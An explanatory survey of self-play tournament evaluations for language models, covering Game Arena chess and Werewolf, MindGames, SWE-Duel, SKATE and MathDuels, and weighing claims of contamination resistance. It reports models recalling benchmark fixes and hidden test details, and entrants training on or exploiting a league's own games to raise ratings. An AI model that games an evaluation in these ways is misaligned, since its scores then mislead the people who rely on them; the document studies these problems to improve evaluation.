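# Are adversarial self-play tournaments immune to contamination and overfitting?

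## How tournament evaluations work and why they are called contamination-resistant

A self-play tournament is an evaluation in which AI systems serve as each other's opponents. Two models might play chess, or one might write a problem for the other to solve, and a rating rule turns the wins and losses into a ranking. Most tests of language models instead give every model the same fixed set of questions with known answers and score it by the share it gets right. Several research groups and companies set up tournament leagues in 2025 and 2026. Most of them gave the same reason, that fixed question sets become less useful over time and that competition should do so more slowly or not at all.

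### How a fixed benchmark wears out

SWE-bench Verified, a well-documented case, is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, built from real issues in open-source Python projects. A model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its change satisfies tests hidden from it. But the issue, the human-written repair and the tests are all on the public internet, in the kind of repositories that developers train models on.

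In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the check behind that decision. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the reference answer to each task and 15 turns to elicit details of the task from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each of the three could produce the reference fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given little more than a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the line of code that the fix changed. Such knowledge can also help a model pass tests. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description never asked for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that a release of the software from about that time had added it.

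OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit then judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The rise in pass rate shows saturation, a separate problem in which a benchmark has little room left for scores to improve. It doesn't prove that the tasks leaked, since models also got better at programming in those months.

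A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest level anyone has reached, that it can no longer rank them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured this by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the statistical error of that gap. Of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 were highly or very highly saturated. Keeping the test questions private seemed to make little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle the matter. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports from the same study that 54.5% of benchmarks older than five years were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those younger than two, though the trend with age was not statistically significant.

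### Contamination and overfitting

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test material or something similar to it. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that contamination ranges from exact copies to passages that overlap only in meaning. Inexact matches cause most of the difficulty, because a search for matching strings will miss some of them and a recent publication date does not prove that a test is free of them.

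*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) also distinguishes test-data contamination from task contamination. In test-data contamination, the model has trained on the test items themselves or on near-duplicates. In task contamination, it has trained on many other examples of the same kind. The paper's example is GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. A model that has seen three such problems may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may solve the next one by following a familiar pattern. A particular chess game is unlikely to recur move for move, but chess games are all over the web, so any contamination in a chess league will mostly be task contamination.

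Overfitting is improvement on the test that does not carry over to new opponents, rules or tasks. It often occurs together with contamination, which is the presence of test material in the training data, but either can occur without the other. A model may have read a test question during training and learned something general from it. A developer can also overfit without any test item entering the training data, by querying the same test repeatedly, which *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists separately from leaks through the data. If a laboratory tries fifty versions of a model on one benchmark and releases the version with the best score, part of that version's lead will be a fit to those particular questions. The equivalent in a tournament is tuning a model until it beats a known set of opponents. A league could reward such tuning even if it kept its test material entirely out of training data.

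### Four kinds of tournament

The simplest tournaments use an existing game with fixed rules. The largest of these for language models is Kaggle Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and the data-science competition site Kaggle launched in August 2025 with chess. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform after it had added two-player poker and the party game Werewolf. *ZeroSumEval* (Alyahya, Khan and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a few months before Game Arena launched, introduced an open-source framework of the same name that includes chess, poker and the bluffing game Liar's Dice.

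Other tournaments have the entrants write the problems. In MathQuiz, another ZeroSumEval game, one model writes a mathematics question that it must be able to answer itself, and its opponent then tries to answer it. In *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one coding agent adds a feature to a real program and hides a bug in it, and the other reviews the change without being told that a bug exists.

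In other contests, entrants write programs that then face the opponent. This format is older than language models. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, two programs share one simulated memory and each tries to make the other crash. ZeroSumEval's PyJail is similar, but only one side's code runs. One model writes a Python function that guards a secret string, and its opponent tries to extract the string by feeding inputs to the function, choosing each input after seeing the last output.

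The remaining kind is the social game, in which players talk and vote to decide who is eliminated. Game Arena's Werewolf has eight models, two of them secretly werewolves whom the others try to identify and vote out. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) uses a game modeled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models start the game, and in each of five rounds the players confer in private, make speeches, and vote one player out. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models.

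"Self-play" has two meanings. In the strict sense, a system plays copies of itself. DeepMind's 2017 chess program, AlphaZero, learned by playing many millions of games this way. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used strict self-play to check that their Werewolf rules were fair. They had one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, control all eight players for 500 games under each version of the rules, and they adjusted the rules until the villagers' share of wins fell from 73.4% to 56.7%. In the loose sense, used in the phrase "self-play tournament", the players are different models, and "self" means only that the opponents come from the group being tested, called the field. The difference matters for training as well as testing, because the opponent in strict self-play changes as the system learns, while the opponents in a league depend on which other models enter.

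### One chess pairing, from prompt to leaderboard

In Game Arena's chess league, the OpenAI models o3 and GPT-5.2 played each other through a harness, which consists of the prompts, parser, retry rules and time limits. On o3's turn, the harness sends it a short text containing the position in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (a one-line code for where every piece stands), the moves so far and the colour o3 is playing. The text also instructs o3 to play its strongest move, because a model might otherwise reasonably interpret the request as a friendly game. The list of moves is included partly because some earlier models misread the one-line code but could follow a written game.

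The model reasons in writing and ends with a single move in standard notation, such as Nf3 for a knight to the square f3. It gets no list of legal moves. If the move is illegal or garbled, the harness sends a message that it was not legal and prompts the model again, without explaining the error. The model has three retries, and a fourth failure in a row loses the game. A loss in the table can therefore mean either checkmate or that the model lost track of the board. The best-performing Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five.

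The tournament is a round-robin, in which every model plays every other. Each pair plays 40 games, 20 with each model as White, so that the advantage of moving first cancels out. A draw counts as half a win. The published chess results cover eleven models, which makes 55 pairings and 2,200 games, or 400 games per model. Google's launch announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, had promised more than a hundred matches per pair, so the published ranking is based on fewer games than originally planned.

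The results go into a payoff matrix, a table with one row and one column per model. Each cell holds the row model's average score against the column model, so the cell in the o3 row and the GPT-5.2 column holds o3's average score over those 40 games. A leaderboard reduces this table to one number per model.

### From results to a rating

Game Arena does the compressing with the Bradley-Terry model and reports the result on the scale of Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use for human players. Both rest on the same assumption, that the chance of one player beating another depends only on the difference between their two numbers:

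$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings, and because a draw counts as half a point, $P$ is best read as A's expected score per game. Game Arena rated o3 at 1009 and GPT-5.2 at 933. The difference is 76 points, so the power of ten is about 0.65 and $P$ is 1/1.65, or 61%. Over 40 games, o3's expected score is a little more than 24 points. The 95% confidence intervals, 928 to 1107 for o3 and 849 to 1018 for GPT-5.2, overlap widely, so their order is uncertain.

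Elo updates ratings after every game by moving points from the loser to the winner, with more points moving after an upset. Ratings can therefore track a human player's improvement or decline, but they also depend on the order of the games. Bradley-Terry instead uses all the games at once and finds the ratings that make the whole record of results most probable, so their order doesn't matter. Khan, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), who ran more than 7,000 ZeroSumEval games among 13 models, preferred Bradley-Terry, reasoning that a language model's skill is fixed by its weights and does not change between games.

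The formula uses only rating differences, so the zero point is arbitrary. Game Arena sets its lowest-rated model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero, so a score of 1009 has no meaning outside this list. To relate the scores to chess strength more broadly, the organisers also matched the models against the chess engine Stockfish at several skill settings. Each fixed setting is an anchor, a reference that does not change when the set of competing models changes. The organisers caution that the conversion is less reliable for models whose strength falls outside the range of those settings.

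Other leagues use close variants of Elo. SWE-Duel fits the same curve in natural logarithms, so one unit equals about 174 Elo points. Agent Island has seven players at a time, so it uses the Plackett-Luce model, in which a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength of everyone in the game. With two players, this is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. All of these methods rate players on a single scale, so they can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

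Game Arena ranks models separately for each game. In poker, every pair of models plays 20,000 hands. Each shuffled deck is dealt twice, with the seats swapped, so that both models get the same cards. The poker ranking is quite different from the chess ranking. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which came first in chess, lost money at poker, and GPT-5.2, which came fourth in chess, won the most.

### The case for immunity

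The argument that competition protects an evaluation from contamination and overfitting has four premises. Each premise depends on a different part of the tournament, and different projects rely on different premises.

The premise most relevant to contamination is that there is no answer key to memorise. A chess game soon reaches a position that nobody has recorded, and the right move depends on that position. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that the depth of the play "precludes rote memorization". Minn and colleagues make a stronger claim about contests in which the entrants write the tasks. They write that the tasks are created at evaluation time, "so no content exists in advance to leak". The premise depends on a fixed game being too large to memorise, or on the entrants' tasks being new.

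Another premise is that opponents adapt, which leaves no fixed target to fit. Murphy has agents "compete against other adaptive agents rather than face a fixed task set". Khan and colleagues argue that a player that recites stored moves becomes predictable, so recitation is "penalized naturally by threat of exploitation" by the opponent. Game Arena's poker gives opponents an unusually good chance to exploit such a player, because hands come in blocks of 100, each model receives the full history of the block, and both players' cards are revealed after every hand, even when one of them folded. The penalty still depends on opponents being able to spot a narrow habit and punish it. This premise is also the main reason to expect tournaments to resist overfitting, because a skill fitted to one opponent should fail against the next.

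The claim that difficulty rises with the strength of the field mainly addresses saturation. Google's announcement says of games that "difficulty increases with the opponent's intelligence". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called the league an "objective & evergreen benchmark" in a post that Chess.com reproduced in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*. Unlike an exam, a league has no top mark, so in Murphy's phrase "new models can always outperform the current leading player". Alyahya and colleagues combine two separate benefits when they write of "minimizing the risk of overfitting and saturation". A league could avoid saturation without avoiding overfitting, since it could go on separating its entrants for years by a skill that is useless anywhere else. The claim also depends on stronger opponents continuing to enter and on a relative rating, which removes the ceiling on scores.

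The last premise is that outcomes are objective, as checkmate is in chess. Google describes games as giving a "clear, unambiguous signal of success", and SWE-Duel decides each turn by running test suites, not by asking a model. Other tournaments rely on judges. In *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one model writes questions, two others debate them, and a committee of five models picks the winner. Two judges drawn at random agreed 53% of the time before discussing a debate and 64% afterwards. ZeroSumEval's debate game also uses a jury of models, and in Agent Island players who have just lost give the verdict, so even by their makers' own accounts, not every tournament meets this premise. Where the premise does apply, it depends on the rules of the game and on the harness that enforces them. A trustworthy ranking also requires that a repeat run of the same tournament would produce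 much the same order.

### "Resistant" and "proof"

The makers' claims for these leagues vary in strength, sometimes within a few lines. Murphy uses "Saturation- and Contamination-Resistant" in the title and "limiting the risk of contamination" in the text. Zhao and colleagues write that debate between models "reduces contamination risks". The download page for the *SWE-Duel* software has "Contamination-resistant" in its heading and "contamination-proof" in the line below.

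"Contamination-proof" and "contamination-resistant" are different claims that need different evidence. "Contamination-proof" means that no entrant can gain from having trained on the test material or related material, so one clear counterexample refutes it. "Contamination-resistant" means that such gains are smaller than they would be on a fixed question set, and testing it requires comparing how much the same exposure helps in each setting. Minn and colleagues also make a third claim, narrower than either, that "these specific tasks cannot appear in earlier training data". This is close to true by definition for a bug that an agent invented after its opponent's training ended, but it rules out only exact copies. The opponent may still have practised on thousands of similar bugs.

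## Memorised play and training on the games

A complete chess game has no answer key to memorise, but a model can benefit from its training data without having seen the whole game before. It may recall particular positions and openings, or follow a published strategy. Its training data may include match logs from earlier tournaments. Its developer may also train it on the same games that the tournament uses, through reinforcement learning that rewards it for winning.

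### How much of a chess game a model could recall

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, estimated how long a game stays within known positions. They generated 50 games, choosing each move from the three that the engine Stockfish rated highest, and looked up every position in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong human players. The share of known positions was high at first, fell quickly, and was lowest around move thirty. It rose again late in the game only because they also counted every position with seven or fewer pieces as known, since complete tables of best play exist for these. Exact recall therefore doesn't undermine the premise for the long middle of a game.

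Pleiss and colleagues then tested how much familiarity helps, using 1,500 positions in three sets of 500. The familiar positions each occur in at least 1,000 games in the database, and nearly all are openings. For the random-play positions, they made ten random legal moves for each side from the normal start and discarded any position already in the database. These positions are new, but they keep most of the pieces and much of the usual pawn structure. For the random-placement positions, they placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares and kept only legal positions absent from the database, almost none of which could arise in a real game.

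Each model received a position in the same one-line code that Game Arena uses and had one attempt at a move. The score was centipawn loss, which is how much the move worsens the player's position according to Stockfish, in hundredths of a pawn. The best move scores 0. Losses are capped at 1,000, which is also the score for an illegal move. The table gives the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets.

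| Model | Familiar | Random play | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (63%) | 893 (82%) | 989 (96%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14%) | 514 (28%) | 849 (68%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3%) | 441 (21%) | 838 (65%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest reasoning setting | 35 (2%) | 434 (17%) | 830 (72%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning setting | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8%) | 729 (52%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12%) |

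The GPT rows use moves written as start and end squares, while the Claude and Gemini rows use standard chess notation, so small gaps between companies mean little. The GPT models showed the same pattern in both notations. Claude's last figure is somewhat too high because Claude hit a limit on answer length in 200 of the 500 random-placement positions. Without those answers, its illegal-move rate was 54%.

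Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. On the random-placement boards, even the legal moves of the GPT models with little or no reasoning were no better than random legal moves. On familiar positions, GPT-5's legal moves lost about a quarter as much as random ones.

Moving GPT-5 from minimal to moderate reasoning cut its average loss by 77% on familiar positions, 85% on random-play positions and 65% on random-placement positions. Pleiss and colleagues point out that the model used about 17,000 tokens on each random-placement position, compared with 3,400 on a familiar one, and improved less per token. They take this as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies memory. The random-play results don't fit that interpretation well, because the largest relative improvement came on these positions, which were not in the database, and the reasoning model made no illegal moves on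 them.

Strange positions may also be harder, and Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random-placement positions, compared with 3.4% of the random-play positions and 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must get out of it at once, so most otherwise legal moves are illegal. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 gave an illegal move in 21.9% of the random-placement positions where it was in check and in only 0.9% of the others, so almost all of its illegal moves there came when it was in check. Check explains less for weaker models. When GPT-4o was not in check, its illegal-move rate in standard notation still rose from 32.7% in random-play positions to 51.7% in random-placement positions.

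Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence, because the rules are the same on every board and a player who knows them should slow down in a strange position but not make more illegal moves. The evidence on move quality is weaker. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by self-play without human games, made no illegal moves, but its average loss also ranged from 4 in its best set to 54 in its worst. So some of the decline in the language models' play is probably due to harder positions.

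The experiment is a reason to doubt that a chess league's ratings predict play on strange boards, but not to doubt that they measure play in normal chess. League games start in familiar positions and move on to new but ordinary ones, never to boards with randomly placed pieces. Game Arena's harness also supplies the move history and allows retries.

The six rows of the table also rank in the same order in all three columns, although some of the gaps are tiny. Familiarity raised every model's level of play without changing which model was better. A league rating is relative, so if all entrants have read much the same chess material, the benefit largely cancels out of the ranking. Unequal exposure would distort the ranking, for example if one developer had trained heavily on chess and the others had not.

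### A small model trained on chess puzzles

Heavy training on one kind of position can produce high scores on new positions of that kind but very little else. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) built a model, KinGPT, to demonstrate this in response to claims that language models with extra chess training understand the game. KinGPT has 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the models Tang compared it with, and was trained only on pairs of positions and best moves. Tang trained the strongest version on 13.3 million puzzle positions from the chess site Lichess and about 55,000 positions from engine games. Tang kept the test positions out of the puzzle data.

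On 300 checkmate puzzles, KinGPT found a correct move in 84.6% of positions, compared with 27.9% for ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on games, puzzles and chess websites. Across 20 other themed puzzle sets, KinGPT got the first move right 70.3% of the time, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on chess puzzles. The second comparison is less exact because the two scores come from different random samples of puzzles.

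A version of KinGPT trained only on the engine games found the correct move in about 2% of the puzzle positions, and only 28% of its answers were legal moves. Tang suggests that training on games may not easily produce skill at puzzles. But this version saw less than 0.5% as many positions as the puzzle-trained versions, so the amount of training data could explain the failure as well as the kind of data.

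Tang also found that small changes to a prompt could affect the models' answers more than one would expect of a player who knew the rules. Adding the number of moves to checkmate raised the share of legal answers from 5.5% to 20% for OpenLLaMA but cut it from 19.3% to 3.1% for RedPajama. Both are general models with 3 billion parameters.

KinGPT is close to a pure case of task contamination. It was trained on millions of similar puzzles, though not on the test positions, so its score is almost no evidence of its abilities at other tasks. A league is more demanding than a fixed set of puzzles because a player has to get through a whole game. But a high rating in a league that uses only one type of game could come from equally narrow training.

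### The Sicilian Defence and twenty set openings

In Game Arena's ordinary chess league, the models all favoured the Sicilian Defence, one of the most heavily studied openings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore ran a second league, called Chess Opening, in which each game started from one of the 20 most popular pairs of first moves on Lichess, one by White and one by Black.

The ranking hardly changed. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had trailed Gemini 3 Pro Preview by 28 points in the ordinary league and now led it by 10, 1263 to 1253, but both gaps are well within the margin of error. The other nine models kept their places. The largest rating change was o3's fall from 1009 to 934, which is small compared with the gap of almost 300 points between o3 and the two Gemini models.

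This is good evidence that the ranking did not depend on one favourite opening. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) describes the variant as a way to separate calculation from recalled theory, but it is much weaker for that purpose. After one move per side, nearly all of the opening is still to be played, and the 20 most popular starts are also among the best documented. A model with a broad knowledge of openings would lose almost nothing from the change.

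The timing of the stronger models' advantage is better evidence. According to Stockfish's evaluations, the models were roughly level in the opening, and the stronger ones gained their advantage in the middle of the game. Weaker models also made most of their illegal attempts late. In games with many retries, typically only 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute this partly to memorised openings. If they are right, recall makes the models look more alike early on, and play in less familiar positions decides most of the ranking.

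A stronger version of the test would start games from the random-play positions or from Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the back row of pieces. Pleiss and colleagues propose using rare but reachable positions, matched with familiar ones on material and number of legal moves. This matching would also remove much of their own problem with difficulty.

### Strategies that anyone can look up

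For some games, the best strategy is public even though no list of moves is. Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a three-card poker game, have complete published solutions, so a model that has read them can play perfectly without working anything out. The solutions also make these games useful for measuring play in a league. Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026), in *Cards Against Contamination*, searched public training data for games and found *Zork* and other text adventures in C4, a large collection of web text. They argue that generating fresh instances of a known game does not help much, because the best way to play stays the same across instances.

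Game Arena's organisers had to deal with a dominant strategy in Werewolf, a game in which the Seer learns one player's role each night and the Doctor protects one player from the werewolves. In pilot games under the standard rules, the Seer announced their role immediately and the Doctor protected them every night, so the werewolves could not remove the player who was exposing them. Models could follow this strategy with little of the persuasion and lie detection that the game is meant to test.

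The organisers changed several rules. The Doctor may no longer protect themselves, or protect the same player two nights in a row. A tied vote now eliminates nobody, and the order of speaking and voting now rotates. In the self-play test described earlier, these changes lowered the villagers' win rate from 73.4% to 56.7%.

The intermediate results make it less clear which change mattered. Banning self-protection brought the rate down only to 72.4%. Changing the tie rule and fixing the order of play brought it down to 60.6%. The last version banned consecutive protection, the change aimed most directly at the recipe, and also rotated the order of play. The rate fell by another 3.9 points, less than the uncertainty in the comparison. So the tie rule or the order of play may have caused most of the drop.

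We also can't tell from the win rates whether the model learned the strategy from its training data or worked it out itself. This makes little practical difference for the league, because as long as a simple strategy wins most games, the results mostly show which models can play it.

### Match logs as training data

Tournaments produce large amounts of suitable training data. Game Arena has published its complete game records, including the models' written reasoning where it was available. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, to which 76 teams submitted 944 agents. The organisers released records of 29,571 games and name training as one intended use.

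Publishing game logs is useful because outsiders can check the results and study how models fail. But training on them exposes a model to the rules, the prompt format and the habits of opponents it may later face. This can help the model even if no future game repeats an old one.

Alrashed and colleagues measured how much a small amount of such training can help. They further trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 examples. Of these, 2,000 came from strong play in a trading card game, with commentary on each move, and the rest were general text exchanges of a kind the model already knew. The model's win rate rose from 16% to 30% against a program that tries each legal move in five random continuations and picks the move that wins most often.

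Alrashed and colleagues call this the effect of contamination, but some of the gain may have come from the small model learning to write its moves in the right format. In their main tests, the software replaces any wrongly formatted answer with a random legal move. A more lenient parser raised the much larger Qwen3-235B from about 20% to about 33% against a weaker setting of the same opponent, without any training. The small model may have partly learned to play better too. Either change would raise its place in a league, though better formatting has little to do with strategy.

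### Reinforcement learning on the tournament's own games

The MindGames competition is the clearest case of entrants training on the evaluation itself. Its Generalization Track used three games: Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide troops among battlefields; a repeated three-player prisoner's dilemma; and the word-clue game Codenames. Teams developed their agents on an open online ladder with these games, then submitted frozen versions for a final evaluation.

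The team In2AI used reinforcement learning on the three games to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The team entered the trained model in both the small-model division and the division with no size limit, and won both. In the unlimited division, the model finished ahead of GPT-5, which competed with prompting alone, and narrowly beat the runner-up, by 38.0 rating points to 37.1. Training on game records was the usual approach among small models, used by four of the six entries that reached the top three in the two tracks.

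In2AI broke no rule, and its agent was good at the three games. The result shows that training on three known games can outweigh a very large difference in general ability, but it gives no reason to think that an 8-billion-parameter model reasons better about strategy in general than GPT-5 does. Another entry, a much smaller network with 6.8 million parameters, won 78.4% of its Colonel Blotto games and used language models only as teachers during training.

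Some teams also reported overfitting. RLGaming found that its trained agents overfitted to particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto and learned to always defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Wang and colleagues conclude that many of the learned strategies seem to exploit the training opponents and would need a wider range of opponents to become more general.

However, *SPIRAL* (2025) reports that language models trained by self-play on simple two-player games improved at general reasoning. The opponent improved along with the model, and training against a fixed opponent failed.

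*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method. SPIRAL had used tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. For *GameSmith*, a language model wrote 26 more games, and a second model implemented each one independently to check that the code matched the rules. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, first learned from records of a larger model playing these games against itself, and then played against copies of itself. Li and colleagues tested the trained model on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, logic, and spatial reasoning and tracking.

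| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Mean score on 13 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 45.5 |
| Larger model's play, three SPIRAL games | 60.6 |
| Larger model's answers to non-game reasoning problems | 60.8 |
| Larger model's play, SPIRAL and new games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

The third row is a control in which imitating the larger model's reasoning on ordinary problems helped almost as much as imitating its play, so most of the jump from 45.5 came from the larger model, not from games. Mistral-Nemo, another of the four models tested, scored 5.8 points higher after training on the non-game problems than on the new games, and slightly lower after training on the three SPIRAL games than with no training.

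Training on a wider variety of games seemed to help. With the amount of training data fixed, the mean score rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. Transfer was uneven. Imitating the larger model's play of all the games added 28.5 points on logic and 18.9 on spatial reasoning and tracking, which the games exercise directly, but only 6.7 on knowledge.

These results show that training on games can teach a model more than those games. They also suggest that a few fixed games, which most leagues offer, are a poor choice for teaching general skill. Gains on written benchmarks don't establish how well an agent trained for the MindGames competition would play a fourth game.

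### Private cards and invented rules

One remedy is to use a game that no model can have studied. Alrashed and colleagues built TCG-Bench around a new trading card game similar to *Magic: The Gathering*. The engine is public, including the order of play, the types of card and the conditions for winning. The official evaluation uses 30 private cards, so a developer who knows everything about the engine still can't know which of them work well together. Other researchers can try out the system with a separate, public set of cards.

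The design assumes that an adversary can read the engine's code, scrape the website and try to reconstruct the cards from logs, but can't reach the private storage. If the cards leak, the organisers replace them and keep the engine. Models play against the program that tries out random continuations, not against each other, but a league could use private cards in the same way.

A model needs a description of each card to play, so the prompt has to include the private card text. When the organisers test a commercial model through its developer's servers, as they did with Gemini and Grok models, they send that text to the developer. Nothing suggests that any company has used it, but the protection then depends partly on the companies' data policies.

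The other problem is comparing scores before and after the cards change. Alrashed and colleagues expect a refresh to preserve comparability, but their own two sets differ considerably in difficulty. Against the same opponent at the same setting, Qwen3-235B won about 33% of its games with the private cards and about 19% with the open ones. A new private set could shift every score by a similar amount, and the organisers would need to retest old models to correct for it. Alrashed and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of secrecy, writing that "immunity is not provable".

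Joshi instead changed the rules of chess. In Regent Chess, a player can secretly transfer the king's special status to another piece, and wins by capturing whichever enemy piece holds it. Each turn, the model being tested gives a move and its probabilities for where the opponent's special piece is. In two batches of games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures where it had put the chance that the piece was the special one at 50% or more, and it was right in one of them.

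Captures are a biased sample, because players tend to leave less important pieces exposed. Even so, the model was badly wrong about its own reliability, and Joshi notes that a model with this fault can still win the game. A win under unfamiliar rules therefore doesn't guarantee that the model understood them. Much of ordinary chess also applies in Regent Chess, and future models can train on the rules because Joshi has published them.

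### When knowledge of a game counts as skill

Human grandmasters memorise openings and endgames, and rating systems don't correct for this. If a league is meant only to show which model plays the best chess, it should count remembered theory too. Likewise, if a developer trains a model on chess because users want to play chess with it, the resulting skill should count.

Problems arise when people treat the rating as a sign of broader ability. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say the abilities their games test apply directly to decisions in finance, supply chains and disaster response. That claim depends heavily on whether a model plays well because it can plan or because it has seen a lot of chess. The name of MindGames' Generalization Track raises a similar problem, since the teams knew all three games in advance and could train on them.

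An evaluator can ask entrants what they trained on, but can rarely verify the answer. Changing the game is more informative. Some of the variants that Li and colleagues propose change only how the game looks in text, such as the marks or coordinates on a tic-tac-toe board. A model that understands the game should play these just as well. Others change the rules or the board size, so a memorised strategy may stop working.

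A rule change has to be large enough to affect the outcomes of games. Li and colleagues checked this by replaying games under the old and new rules with the same random seeds. Some changes altered the outcome of only 2% of games, and others altered all of them. Organisers who added a 2% variant to a league would learn very little, because the old strategy would still win almost every time.

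## When the competing models write the questions

Chess and poker leagues use games that are described in every entrant's training data. A league can avoid this by having the entrants write the questions, so that each question is new to the models that answer it. But the entrants share much of their training text and usually do better when other models get their questions wrong, and both facts influence what they write.

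### Setting and answering a question in SKATE

Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, had six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI write short Python programs and predict what each other's programs would print. One program from their experiments numbers the letters of "hello" from zero and adds up the positions of letters whose character codes exceed 108. Only the "o" qualifies, so it prints 4.

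In each of the game's 50 rounds, every model writes one program and nine wrong answers to go with it. An isolated test environment runs the program to find the right answer, so nobody has to trust a judge or the model that wrote the program. The program must run without errors and differ enough from that model's earlier programs, according to an automatic measure of text similarity. A model that fails these checks three times sets no question that round.

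All six models, including the setter, then answer the question in multiple-choice form, with the right answer and three of the nine wrong ones as options. Models were sensitive to which options they saw and in what order, so each model answers many reshuffled versions until the standard error of its success rate falls to five percentage points.

The ranking compares models' success rates in pairs. The model with the higher rate wins, but a gap below five points is a draw. These results update TrueSkill ratings, which resemble Elo ratings but also record how uncertain each player's rating is. The prompt encourages models to write questions that they can answer and their opponents can't, but the ratings cover only answering, with no separate reward for writing questions.

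### MathDuels and the Rasch model

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) rated models on writing problems as well as solving them. Its 19 entrants, some of which were the same model at high and low reasoning effort, each wrote 30 problems across six areas of mathematics. To write a problem, a model first wrote a prompt for creating a hard problem in a given area. It then followed that prompt to produce a problem and an answer, which had to be a single mathematical expression. Finally, it rewrote the problem to make it harder.

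Every model except the author attempts the problem, and software checks whether each answer is equivalent to the author's. If any solver disagrees with the author, a verifier (GPT-5.4 at high effort) reads the problem, the author's answer, and the solvers' answers and reasoning. It decides whether the problem has exactly one well-defined solution and, if so, which answer is correct. The verifier rejected 11 of the 570 problems, which left 559 problems and 10,062 attempts.

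Xu and colleagues scored these attempts with the Rasch model, a method from educational testing. It gives each solver an ability $s$ and each problem a difficulty $d$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-d)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a problem in place of one of the players. A solver with ability 2 has a 73% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 1, 50% at difficulty 2 and 27% at difficulty 3. For a solver with ability 0, the chances are 27%, 12% and 5%. The fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the right and wrong answers. It includes a small penalty, without which the estimated difficulty of a problem that everyone solved would go to minus infinity.

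The rating model assumes that problems have the same order of difficulty for every solver. A solver that is strong in combinatorics but weak in topology breaks this assumption, so its rating depends on which kinds of problems the other entrants happened to write.

An author's rating is the average difficulty of its valid problems. The overall rating is the mean of the solving and writing ratings.

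### Strong solvers with easy questions

Xu and colleagues found that the models best at answering questions were not always the best at writing them. The table shows five of the 19 entrants, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Solving rating | Writing rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 2268 (1) | 1473 (2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2214 (2) | 1624 (1) |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 1972 (5) | 1123 (13) |
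| Grok 4.20, high effort | 1950 (7) | 1020 (19) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 1264 (19) | 1226 (8) |

GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall, 1919 to 1870, because the other models solved only 62.9% of its problems on average. The confidence intervals overlap, so its lead is uncertain. Across all 19 entrants, better solvers tended to write harder problems, with some large exceptions. The rank correlation between solving and writing ratings was about 0.6. Part of the scatter is probably noise, since each writing rating is based on at most 30 problems.

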